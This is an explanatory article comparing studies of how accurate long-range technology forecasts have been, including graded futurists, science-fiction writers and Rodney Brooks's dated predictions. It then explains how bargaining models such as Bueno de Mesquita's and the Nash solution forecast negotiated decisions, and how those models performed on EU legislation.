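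Kay's point suggests another reason for computing's high score. If graders ask only whether an innovation existed by 2000, a forecast still counts as correct when the innovation arrived 15 years early. Forecasters can therefore score well in a fast-moving field even if they badly underestimate its speed.

### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

The two most quoted results on long-range forecasts seem to contradict each other. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those made 11 or more years ahead did. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead were 76% accurate on average.

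Lead time can't explain this, because Fye and colleagues left out forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. The military forecasts had longer lead times than the ones that mostly failed. The grading rules differed a great deal, however:

| | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the forecast | An event will happen in a stated year | A technology will be available by 2020 |
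| Counts as a success | The event happens within 30% of the lead time on either side of that year | A tested system, a product on sale or experimental use, in any technologically developed country |
| Arrives many years early | Miss | Success |
| Arrives a few years late | Success | Miss |

A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 has a lead time of 24 years, so Fye and colleagues' rule would accept anything between about 2013 and 2027. A weapon that first worked in 2005 would be a miss under that rule, which in effect grades the date, but a success under Kott and Perconti's, which grades whether the technology had become possible.

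Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements they felt qualified to judge, using public information and giving partial credit to forecasts that were half right. When the graders disagreed, the researchers gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

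Some of these choices made the test harder. Kott and Perconti turned "X may be possible if research goes well" into "X will be available", and they kept forecasts that contradicted each other. For example, one author expected laser weapons that could destroy aircraft, and another expected no laser weapons on air or ground platforms. Other choices made the test easier. The researchers dropped statements that were too vague to grade and didn't count important technologies that all five authors had missed, although they consider such omissions as serious as false predictions.

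The forecasts may also have influenced the outcome, because several came from people in or close to the US military, which then helped decide what to develop. Both researchers held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they conclude that such forecasts are useful for planning research. They also report that accuracy rises to 89% if a forecast counts as correct for pointing to a line of research that has advanced and is still active, even if it has not produced a working weapon.

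As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did better. Those on sensing, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. The difference is statistically significant whether or not half-true forecasts count as successes. Fye and colleagues also found computing forecasts more accurate, even though they penalised forecasts when the technology arrived earlier than predicted. Fast progress is therefore probably not the whole reason these forecasts do better.

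### Trends, experts and lead time

Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while expert judgement produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Expert judgement therefore seems better for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when.

Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a number of well-known futurists in 2022, blames many of their worst errors on the assumption that exponential growth would continue or speed up. In 2001, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and long-lived populations were gaining even less.

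This doesn't contradict Fye and colleagues, because Kurzweil had exaggerated the trend before extending it. A correct trend can also lead to a false prediction. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon roughly foresaw how far the cost of phone lines would fall, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He knew mobile phones were spreading but didn't work out how they would affect demand for fixed lines. Extending a price trend is therefore safer than predicting what people will do at the new price.

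Luu found better forecasts among people with deep knowledge of their field. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu judged about half of them correct. But Luu chose Yegge and the other good forecasters because he remembered them as accurate, so their records can't be used to estimate how often experts are right. He also gives a counterexample, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who was as well informed as anyone but said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

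The effect of lead time is clearest when the forecaster stays the same. In 1999 Kurzweil made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Volunteers later judged about as many of the 2009 predictions true as false, but they judged almost three times as many of the 2019 predictions false as true. Different groups of volunteers judged the two sets, so this is only a rough comparison.

### The dispute over the futurists' record

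In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky set out to test whether long-range forecasts have usually been worthless, which would be a good reason to ignore forecasts of world-changing AI. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

He commissioned Arb Research to grade the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They had thought hard about technology but were famous for their stories, so choosing them shouldn't favour people who happened to guess right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reports the results. The team collected about a third of the three men's non-fiction and extracted every prediction it could find. Most had no date, so the team usually assumed the author's average lead time.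 For predictions at least 30 years ahead, the results were:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the third group | Hit rate counting it as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

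Luu's figures are far lower, at 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Dixon. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as essentially correct. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one admirer had cited as evidence and found that four of its 59 predictions were correct.

Part of the gap exists because the two men graded different people. Kurzweil is the only futurist they both discuss. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score significantly higher than the futurists he graded, even if near misses counted as wrong.

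Karnofsky's percentages leave out both ambiguous predictions and near misses, while Luu's leave out only the ambiguous ones. The table's last column counts both kinds as wrong, which lowers the overall rate by only seven points. The drop is larger in small groups, such as Asimov's predictions purely about technology, where the hit rate falls from 73% to 48%.

They also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb's graders marked as correct a passage saying computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity. Luu would exclude it, because a statement that something may happen can't turn out false. He would also exclude some predictions that an existing trend would become more important. Removing such easy successes would lower the writers' hit rates, though Luu doesn't calculate by how much.

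Yegge's predictions best show how much the strictness of grading affects a score, because Luu graded the same nine in two ways. They score 4.5 out of nine when taken exactly as written, and between seven and eight with credit for being right about the general direction. Lenient grading could therefore raise a record from 50% to more than 80%, but that isn't enough to explain the difference between 7% and 86%.

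The score for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions also depends on how the graders' ratings are combined. Karnofsky relies on an analysis that added up all the individual ratings, of which 12% were "true" and 52% "false". Luu objects that the volunteer graders skipped many questions, so the totals give some predictions more weight than others. He instead averages the ratings for each prediction, and finds that only three of 105 (3%) round to "true". But averaging also pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, and only 32 (30%) round to "false".

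Grading alone can't show whether 44% is a good score, because there is no baseline to compare it with. Scores also depend on how hard the predictions are. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who made extreme claims, and one of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would have invented time travel. Arb's graders tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from one to five. On the two hardest levels, Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong, while Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong. However, the graders knew what had happened, which can make a correct prediction seem more obvious than it was.

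Luu's strict standard is better for anyone who has to rely on a date, since a prediction that comes true ten years late would have misled them. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a near miss is some evidence that they can. His data suggest that Asimov and Clarke could, to a modest degree. The data don't show that such people know which of their predictions to trust, because he didn't ask Arb to assess the writers' confidence.

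Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual guesses, because researchers spent thousands of hours on them and stated probabilities. Luu replies that stating a probability adds nothing if the inputs are guesses. In one model that Karnofsky relies on, the probability of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu says someone without deep expertise in computer hardware estimated that input. His objection applies more to that model than to AI forecasts in general, many of which depend less on any one number.

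### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, and he has left the original wording and dates unchanged. This makes his record much easier to check than those of the futurists Luu graded.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions, which many readers considered very pessimistic in 2018, have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. For example, he predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

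His results depend heavily on the form of the predictions. His tables contain 36 "no earlier than" dates, only ten "by" dates, and some events labelled "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes too soon, so it is correct even if the event never happens, and someone who expected no progress at all would have got every one right. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, by contrast, most forecasts counted as wrong if the technology didn't arrive.

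The electric-car prediction was therefore correct, but 2027 would have been a poor estimate of when sales would reach 30%. Brooks acknowledges that this can happen. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, he calls 2032, his earliest date for people on Mars, wildly optimistic, but he still expects to be able to mark the prediction "not wrong".

His most striking success was in AI. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the key paper already existed. He counts this as correct, citing large language models and the 2017 paper that introduced their basic design. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. A stricter grader could object that language models are a form of deep learning.

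He also didn't foresee how much SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. This miss doesn't count against him in the tables because he had made no specific prediction about Falcon 9.

Whether a forecast about self-driving taxis has failed can depend on what counts as driverless. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many people would say that Waymo, Google's sister company, already provides one. Brooks disagrees because remote staff tell the cars what to do in difficult situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for people to confirm that they could pass the dark traffic lights. Brooks has a separate category, "hemming and hawing",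 for cases where something seems to have happened but differs from what companies had promised. The distinction is real, but it lets Brooks decide whether his own prediction failed.

He doesn't always use the stricter definition. When he reviewed his prediction that 50 large US cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028, he counted services with remote help, which made it easier to disprove. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he marked the prediction as correct 18 months early. In mid-2026 he settled seven predictions early in all and left 19 open, five of them labelled "not in my lifetime".

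In 2025 he added five broader predictions for the decade to 2036 that will be harder to grade. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, but he doesn't specify what level of dexterity would prove him wrong.

### What companies and governments wanted

None of these studies separately grades forecasts based on the aims and power of companies or governments. Kott and Perconti deliberately left political and military decisions out of their grading and asked whether a system worked in tests, because armies often put a new technology into service only when they need it.

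As early as 1967, Helmer recommended games in which experts play decision-makers facing intelligent opponents, to make specialists consider matters they would normally ignore. The recommendation comes from his paper on Delphi, quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*. But the graded forecasts from this period are lists of technologies, so they can't show whether such games improved accuracy.

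Arb's data offer an indirect comparison, because the team separated predictions about what technology could do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Across the three writers, about 51% of the technical predictions and 35% of the social ones were correct, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses. More than half of the predictions in each group were Clarke's, so the gap may partly reflect his interests. The gap still fits the idea that people's choices are harder to foresee than technical progress.

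Decisions also settled one of Brooks's few "by" predictions, that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026. Virgin Galactic had stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles, which left Blue Origin as the only company that might do it. In late 2025 Blue Origin was planning new launch sites and more vehicles. But NASA had reopened the competition to land its next astronauts on the Moon, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon landing. Its rocket had already carried paying passengers, so the prediction failed because the company's priorities changed.

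## How bargaining models turn positions and power into a forecast

Blue Origin chose to pause its tourist flights, but many decisions are negotiated by parties that want different things. Bargaining models are formal methods for forecasting what such parties will agree on. The real disputes used as examples here are mostly about European legislation, and none concerns AI.

Most of these models need three numbers for each actor:

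- position: the outcome it argues for, on a scale from 0 to 100
- clout: its potential influence on the decision relative to the other actors
- salience: how much priority it gives to the issue.

### From a dispute to a scale

The forecaster first splits the dispute into issues whose possible outcomes can be placed along a line. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004) describes a European Union directive on tobacco products that experts divided into five issues. One was whether to ban descriptions such as "light" and "mild". Four countries wanted to ban only "light", which the experts placed at 25. Another four wanted to ban both words (50), while seven countries and the European Parliament wanted to ban all such descriptions (100). On this scale, the step from banning two words to banning all of them is twice as large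 as the step from one word to two. This spacing is a judgement, and changing it would change the forecast.

Schneider, Finke and Bailer explain in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* how researchers collected such numbers for 162 issues. They interviewed more than 150 experts, typically Brussels officials who had watched the negotiations, for an average of 100 minutes. The experts placed the two most extreme actors at 0 and 100 and the others in between, and rated each actor's salience. Only 20 of the issues had a true numerical scale, such as an amount of money. On 109, the experts could rank the positions but had to judge the distances between them, and 33 offered only two options.

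Researchers often calculate each member's power in a voting body from the voting rules. The Shapley–Shubik index counts how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one, across every order in which members could join. Suppose three parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The largest party is decisive in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so the party with one vote has as much power as the party with 49.

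The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, even between members who disagree about everything. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, therefore also tested his models with equal power for all EU members, which he thinks better reflects how they treat one another. Power is even harder to measure outside voting bodies. Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, note that no general method exists for calculating bargaining power. They propose measuring it by how much the outcome changes when an actor's preferences change.

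### The weighted mean and the weighted median

The simplest actor-based forecast is the average of all the positions, weighted by clout times salience:

weighted mean position = Σ (clout × salience × position) ÷ Σ (clout × salience)

Multiplying by salience reflects the assumption that actors use more of their clout on issues they care about. Here is an invented dispute with four actors:

| Actor | Position | Clout | Salience | Weight (clout × salience) | Weight × position |
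|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 90 | 2,700 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 50 | 3,500 | 280,000 |
| D | 100 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| Total | | | | 12,400 | 720,000 |

The weighted mean is 720,000 ÷ 12,400, or about 58. To find the weighted median, the forecaster adds up the weights, starting from the lowest position, until the sum passes 6,200, half the total. A and B together have 5,700, and adding C brings the sum to 9,200, so the weighted median is C's position, 80.

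The mean represents a compromise in which everyone has some influence, while the median represents a majority vote in which each actor's weight is its number of votes. If each actor prefers whichever option is closer to its own position, no other option can beat the median of 80 in a direct vote. For example, 80 beats 60 by 6,700 to 5,700.

If D loses interest and its salience falls from 80 to 40, the mean position falls only to about 52, but the median position falls from 80 to 40 because A and B now have more than half the total weight. The median switches when D's salience crosses 55, so two experts who rated it 54 and 56 would get medians 40 points apart and means 0.3 points apart.

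The mean is more sensitive than the median to extreme positions. If A demands 0 as a bargaining tactic but wants 30, entering 30 instead of 0 raises the mean from 58 to 65 and leaves the median at 80.

Similar jumps can occur with real data. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint his figures for a dispute among ten European countries over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Four countries wanted 4 years, three wanted 7 and three wanted 10. The weighted mean was 7.4 years and the weighted median was 7, but the countries that wanted 4 or 7 years had only 50.4% of the total weight. If the experts had rated Greece's salience at 60 instead of 70, the median would have been 10 years and the mean still 7.4.

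Bueno de Mesquita handles uncertain inputs by varying them randomly over repeated runs of his models, which gives a range around the forecast. The range allows for errors in the inputs but not for an actor the experts forgot.

### Challenging a rival or leaving it alone

The weighted mean and median leave out the bargaining itself. In Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model, which he developed in the 1980s, each actor looks at every other actor and compares the value of challenging it with the value of leaving it alone:

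value of challenging = S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

value of leaving alone = Q × U(same) + (1 − Q) × [T × U(better) + (1 − T) × U(worse)]

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the rival's salience, from 0 to 1, which the model uses as the probability that the rival resists.
- P is the challenger's chance of winning if the rival resists.
- Q is the probability that nothing changes if the challenger leaves the rival alone. Bueno de Mesquita uses 0.5 when there is no better estimate.
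- T is the probability that, if the rival does move, the move helps the challenger.
- U is the value of each outcome to the challenger. Winning means that the rival adopts the challenger's position, and losing means the reverse.

Suppose the rival's salience is 0.6, the challenger has a 0.7 chance of winning if the rival resists, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. There is a 0.4 chance that the rival doesn't care enough to resist, in which case the challenger wins. Challenging is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82.

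The model values leaving the rival alone by assuming that actors who move without pressure move towards the median. A rival on the far side of the median would therefore come closer to the challenger, so T is 1. If the present situation is worth 0.5 and the improvement is worth 0.7, leaving the rival alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. Challenging is worth 0.22 more, so the actor challenges. With only a 20% chance of winning, challenging would be worth 0.52, and the actor would leave the rival alone.

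A challenger's chance of winning is its position's share of the support from all the actors. Each actor backs whichever of the two positions is closer to its own, and its support equals its weight times the difference between its distances from the two positions. If C challenges B in the four-actor example, C and D provide 268,000 units of support for C's position, and A and B provide 228,000 for B's. C's chance of winning is 268,000 ÷ 496,000, or 54%. If D gave the issue half as much attention, halving its salience, C's chance would fall to 47%.

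The model also estimates each actor's willingness to take risks, based on how much its rivals stand to gain by challenging it, and then repeats the calculation with adjusted utilities. Each actor in a pair assesses the contest from its own side and from the other's, so each round requires four calculations per pair, or 180 for ten countries.

### How positions shift from round to round

Bueno de Mesquita has not published his program, so Scholz and colleagues reconstructed the model from his papers. In their version, the result for each pair depends on whether the two actors expect to gain or lose from a challenge:

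| Expectations | Result |
|---|---|
| Both expect to gain | Conflict, after which the actor with the lower expected gain usually gives in |
| One expects to gain, and the other expects a smaller loss | Compromise, in which the weaker actor moves part of the way |
| One expects to gain, and the other expects a larger loss | The weaker actor adopts the stronger one's position |
| Both expect to lose | Stalemate, in which neither moves |

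In a compromise, the weaker actor moves toward the other by the gap between their positions times the ratio of its expected loss to the other's expected gain. Suppose an actor at 80 expects to gain 0.4 and its rival at 40 expects to lose 0.1. The rival moves a quarter (0.1/0.4) of the 40-point gap, from 40 to 50.

An actor that faces several demands at once gives way to the rival best able to enforce its demand. If the rivals are equally strong, the actor accepts the demand that requires the smallest move. The actors start the next round from their new positions, which change the median and everyone's chances of winning. As Arregui and colleagues describe it, the process stops when the actors expect to lose more than they gain from further negotiation.

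The forecast can depend heavily on when the simulation stops. For the emissions dispute, Bueno de Mesquita's published forecast was 8.35 years, rising to 9.05 if talks went on slightly longer, and the countries agreed on 8.8. In the reconstruction, the median was 8.4 years after one round and 9.9 after each of the next four, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The median never settled, while the mean stayed between 7.3 and 7.6.

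Some of this instability may come from the reconstruction rather than the original model. Scholz and colleagues checked their version against Bueno de Mesquita's published charts, but they only required each country to fall in the right quarter of a chart. They got this match with Q set to 1, which means that rivals never move unless challenged. With Q at 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quarters of one chart. The reconstruction also failed to reproduce an example that Bueno de Mesquita published in 1997.

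### Resolve, hawks and doves

Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model adds a fourth input, called resolve, which measures how much an actor wants an agreement compared with holding firm. Lower scores mean greater resolve, so an actor at 0 refuses any compromise and one at 100 would accept any outcome to get a deal. In *Bruce Bueno de Mesquita*, an E-International Relations interview, he describes ideology as an extreme position combined with great resolve.

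Resolve determines which offers are credible. If nobody is using coercion, an offer is credible only if its distance from the target's position is less than the target's resolve score. A target at position 80 with a resolve score of 30 would consider an offer of 60 but ignore one of 40.

The model also makes actors uncertain about one another. A hawk would rather try to force a rival to give in, even if it suffers losses, while a dove would rather compromise. Under pressure, an actor is either retaliatory and fights back, or pacific and gives in to avoid further losses. Each actor starts by assuming that every rival has a 50% chance of being a hawk and a 50% chance of being retaliatory.

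Actors then revise these probabilities using Bayes' rule. Suppose that, in a given situation, hawks would make a threat 80% of the time and doves 20% of the time. After one threat, the probability that the rival is a hawk rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

A second threat would raise it to 94%. The model itself calculates the frequencies from what each type would do, given what that type would lose by threatening, resisting or giving in.

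In each round, every pair of actors plays a short game of proposals, counter-proposals and possible threats. Each actor tries to make the offer that is best for itself but just good enough to stop its rival from using coercion. An actor's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it receives. The forecast for the round is the weighted mean of all credible proposals, averaged with the results of the previous and next rounds. Positions, clout, salience and resolve can all change between rounds.

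The actors look only one round ahead because they don't know how long the talks will last. The game ends when their combined payoffs, or their combined utility from all the games being played, would be lower in the next round. Bueno de Mesquita calls these "arbitrary heuristic rules" and leaves others to test alternatives. The model's forecasts therefore rest partly on game theory and partly on choices that the theory doesn't justify.

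Resolve scores are also hard to get. He had expert estimates of resolve for only nine EU issues, so for a larger set of 162 he gave every actor a score of 50. This removed the differences between actors that the new variable was meant to capture.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The main alternative to these models comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. It doesn't follow the moves of a negotiation. For each possible outcome, the forecaster calculates how much better off every actor would be than with no deal, then multiplies these gains together. The forecast is the outcome O with the largest product:

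maximise Π [uᵢ(O) − uᵢ(no deal)]

Here uᵢ is the value of an outcome to actor i. Multiplying favours agreements that give everyone something. For example, gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 have a product of 9, although both pairs add up to 10.

The result depends on what each actor expects if the talks fail, which forecasters usually can't observe. *Webappendix to Schneider et al. 2009. Bargaining Power in the European Union* derives this expectation from the actor's worst possible outcome and the number of actors. With four actors, no deal is three-quarters as bad as the worst outcome, so for A, whose worst outcome is 100 points away, no deal is as bad as an outcome 75 points away.

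This rule gives a forecast of about 51 in the four-actor example if utility falls by one unit for each point of distance. Schneider and colleagues also test a version that raises each actor's gain to the power of its capabilities. Using the actors' clout as the exponents moves the forecast to about 56, closer to C, which has the most clout.

Their version with salience had the lowest average error of the models they compared. It treats high salience as a kind of impatience, which makes an actor weaker. The idea comes from a model in which two actors take turns making offers about how to divide a gain. The share of the one who goes first is

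share = (1 − δ of the rival) ÷ (1 − δ of the proposer × δ of the rival)

where δ is the fraction of a deal's value that an actor keeps if the deal comes one round later. If δ is 0.9 for both, the proposer gets 53%. If the proposer is less patient and has a δ of 0.8, it gets only 36%. Schneider and colleagues combine such shares with each actor's chance of making the first proposal, which they estimate from its voting power, and use the results as weights in the Nash solution.

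Salience therefore has opposite effects in the two approaches. If D loses interest, the weighted mean moves away from D's position, but in this version of the Nash solution D would become more patient and gain bargaining power.

Both effects are plausible, because an actor that cares about an issue will put more effort into it but may also be desperate for a deal. Countries applying to join the EU, for example, accepted most of its demands because membership was very valuable to them. An expert who rates an issue as "very important" to an actor could mean that the actor cares what the deal contains or that the actor badly wants a deal. The 2011 model at least has separate inputs for these two meanings.

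The weighted mean approximates the Nash solution when failing to agree would be far worse than any deal, a result that Arregui and colleagues credit to the political scientist Christopher Achen. Suppose each actor loses d² from an outcome at distance d from its position, and loses a much larger amount, K, if there is no deal. Its gain from a deal is then K − d². The Nash solution maximises the weighted product of these gains, which is the same as maximising the sum of weight × ln(K − d²). For large K, each term is approximately weight × (ln K − d²/K), so the best outcome is approximately the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances, which is the weighted mean.

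If the loss is d instead of d², the same steps give the weighted median. The choice between the mean and the median can therefore depend on whether doubling an outcome's distance from an actor's position more than doubles the actor's loss.

### What the models take for granted

All these calculations require a complete list of actors. If a fifth actor with a position of 0, clout of 50 and salience of 80 joined the four-actor dispute, the weighted mean would fall from 58 to 44. In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita was still developing a version in which actors could enter and leave during the game.

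The models are also hard to use for disputes that haven't begun, because a forecaster can't place actors on a scale until it is reasonably clear what they will be deciding.

The assumption that outcomes lie on one line fails when actors trade concessions across issues. Two countries may disagree about both farm subsidies and fishing quotas, but one may care more about subsidies and the other more about quotas. Each can give way on the issue it cares about less, and a model that treats the issues separately will miss the deal. Arregui and colleagues describe an exchange model that searches for such trades between pairs of actors. Finke and Bailer, in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, instead place actors on three dimensions of eurozone reform at once.

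Most of these models account for formal procedures only through their estimates of each actor's power. Achen (2006), in *Institutional realism and bargaining models*, divides political decisions into two stages, loosely regulated bargaining and formal voting, and notes that each influences the other. A weighted mean of 58 may be a reasonable compromise, but it is useless as a forecast if the rules allow a vote only on 0 or 100.

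Bueno de Mesquita doesn't expect his models to be reliable when market forces determine the outcome and no small group of actors can move the market. He also considers them less suitable for groups that negotiate repeatedly, because members can return favours later. In *A decision making model* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1997), he acknowledges giving up some theoretical purity to make the expected-utility model useful in practice.

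The models are particularly weak on timing because they count rounds of bargaining, not weeks or months. Bueno de Mesquita asks experts how long a round is likely to take. If a model stops after five rounds and the experts expect each to last between one and three months, the decision could come five to 15 months later. A forecaster then couldn't tell whether it would meet a one-year deadline, even if the model had forecast the content of the agreement exactly.

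## How accurate bargaining models have been

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's models have a reputation for 90% accuracy. In Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*, the transcript of a public event, the person introducing him says that he claims this rate for predicting political trends and counts the CIA and the US Department of Defense among his fans. The figure comes from work inside the CIA that outsiders can't check. The public evidence comes mostly from European Union legislation, and it makes the model behind the claim look much less accurate. None of the disputes in these tests concerned AI.

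### Feder's evaluation

Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst and intelligence officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, published his evaluation in 1995. It covered the expected-utility model, which he called Policon. CIA analysts supplied the model's inputs and also made their own forecasts, so Feder could compare the two. Bueno de Mesquita reports the results:

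| | Policon | The analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed the right way ("on target") | about 90% | about 90% |
| Exactly right ("bull's eye") | about 60% | about 30% |

He puts the number of cases behind the 90% figure at more than 1,700.

In 2002 Kesten Green, who has tested role play as a way to forecast conflicts, objected that the analysts had also been 90% accurate. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored the bull's eyes, where the model did twice as well as the people who supplied its data. Feder also found that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right.

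The model and the analysts can't often have disagreed about the direction of events, since both predicted it correctly about 90% of the time and the model would otherwise have scored clearly higher. The model's advantage must have been mostly in predicting details, such as how far a government would go.

The bull's eyes are hard to interpret. Bueno de Mesquita writes that the 90% is less clear than he would like, because most evaluators didn't explain how they measured accuracy. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly over a 100-point scale. Someone who always guesses 50 will score a bull's eye 10% of the time if it means within five points of the outcome, and 30% if it means within 15. If a question has only two possible answers, a coin toss will score a bull's eye half the time.

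*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) lists 18 questions that the CIA used his bargaining model to answer, including how fully France would take part in the US Strategic Defense Initiative, who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. The CIA has declassified the questions but not the years it asked them. Predicting Khomeini's successor several years before Khomeini died would be far more impressive than doing so a week before, but the list doesn't show when the model's prediction was made.

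Feder wasn't a neutral grader either, because he had used this kind of analysis himself. He wrote that he and his colleagues had foreseen the fall of several governments with it.

### No rain in Phoenix

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research showed how poorly political experts forecast, doubted that the 90% figure meant much without a baseline. Bueno de Mesquita quotes him as saying that a 90% hit rate is no great achievement for meteorologists predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Tetlock also suspected that the model might do no better than simple averaging, which usually beats individual experts. He did call the record impressive and noted that few social scientists track their accuracy at all.

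Bueno de Mesquita answers that his clients' questions are difficult and that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed journals and books, generally before anyone knew the outcomes. The published forecasts are better evidence than the CIA's cases because anyone can look them up, but he gives no overall score for them.

He does test his newer model, the one he published in full in 2011, against a baseline of no change. Using 1980 data on about 100 countries, the model forecast how democratic each country would be in every year from 1981 to 2008, with one round of bargaining standing for one year. The scale runs from 0 for the most autocratic countries to 100 for the most democratic:

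| Period | Mean error of the model | Mean error of "no change since 1980" |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

Bueno de Mesquita says the changes that the model predicted for the 1980s came later. But someone who needed a forecast for 1985 would have done better assuming no change. After the Cold War, "no change" became an easy baseline to beat, since 72 of the 98 countries he classified changed regime type at some point before 2009. The test is also a hindcast. Its data stop in 1980, but one of the model's inputs relies on a theory of regime change that he and a co-author published in 2009, when they knew how the period had turned out.

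### The 162 European disputes

The EU data allow a fairer comparison because researchers can give every model the same expert estimates and check the forecasts against published laws. A 1994 comparison on EU decisions favoured Bueno de Mesquita's older model, but a larger one in 2006, which used the 162 issues, favoured its rivals. Some of these rivals started from the EU's voting rules, others from bargaining power, coalitions or vote trading. *Evaluating political decision-making models* (Achen, 2009) set out to measure how well the models predicted the actual decisions. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Achen found that the weighted mean position did about as well as any of the models, or better.

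Bueno de Mesquita then ran his 2011 model on the same issues and on nine others for which he had estimates of resolve, the extra input that the model needs. The table gives the mean absolute errors in points on the 100-point scale. His models and the weighted mean treat all actors as equally powerful here:

| Forecast | All 162 issues | 111 new issues | 37 issues with no earlier policy | Nine other issues, with resolve data |
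|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility model | 30.2 | 31.1 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| 2011 model | 22.8 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| Weighted median position | 28.2 | 27.9 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Weighted mean position | 22.5 | 23.8 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
| Nash solution with salience | 19.5 | – | – | – |

A forecaster who guessed 50 on every issue would have missed by 50 points whenever one side won outright on one of the 33 issues with only two options. If outcomes on the other issues were spread evenly, the average error over all 162 would be about 30. The real spread may have been different, but the expected-utility model's error was no smaller than this rough baseline, while the weighted mean's was about a quarter smaller.

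Half of the expected-utility model's EU forecasts missed by more than 20 points. For 60% of them to be bull's eyes by Feder's standard, that standard would have to count some misses of more than 20 points as bull's eyes. The model may have done much better on the CIA's questions, but that precision clearly didn't carry over to the EU.

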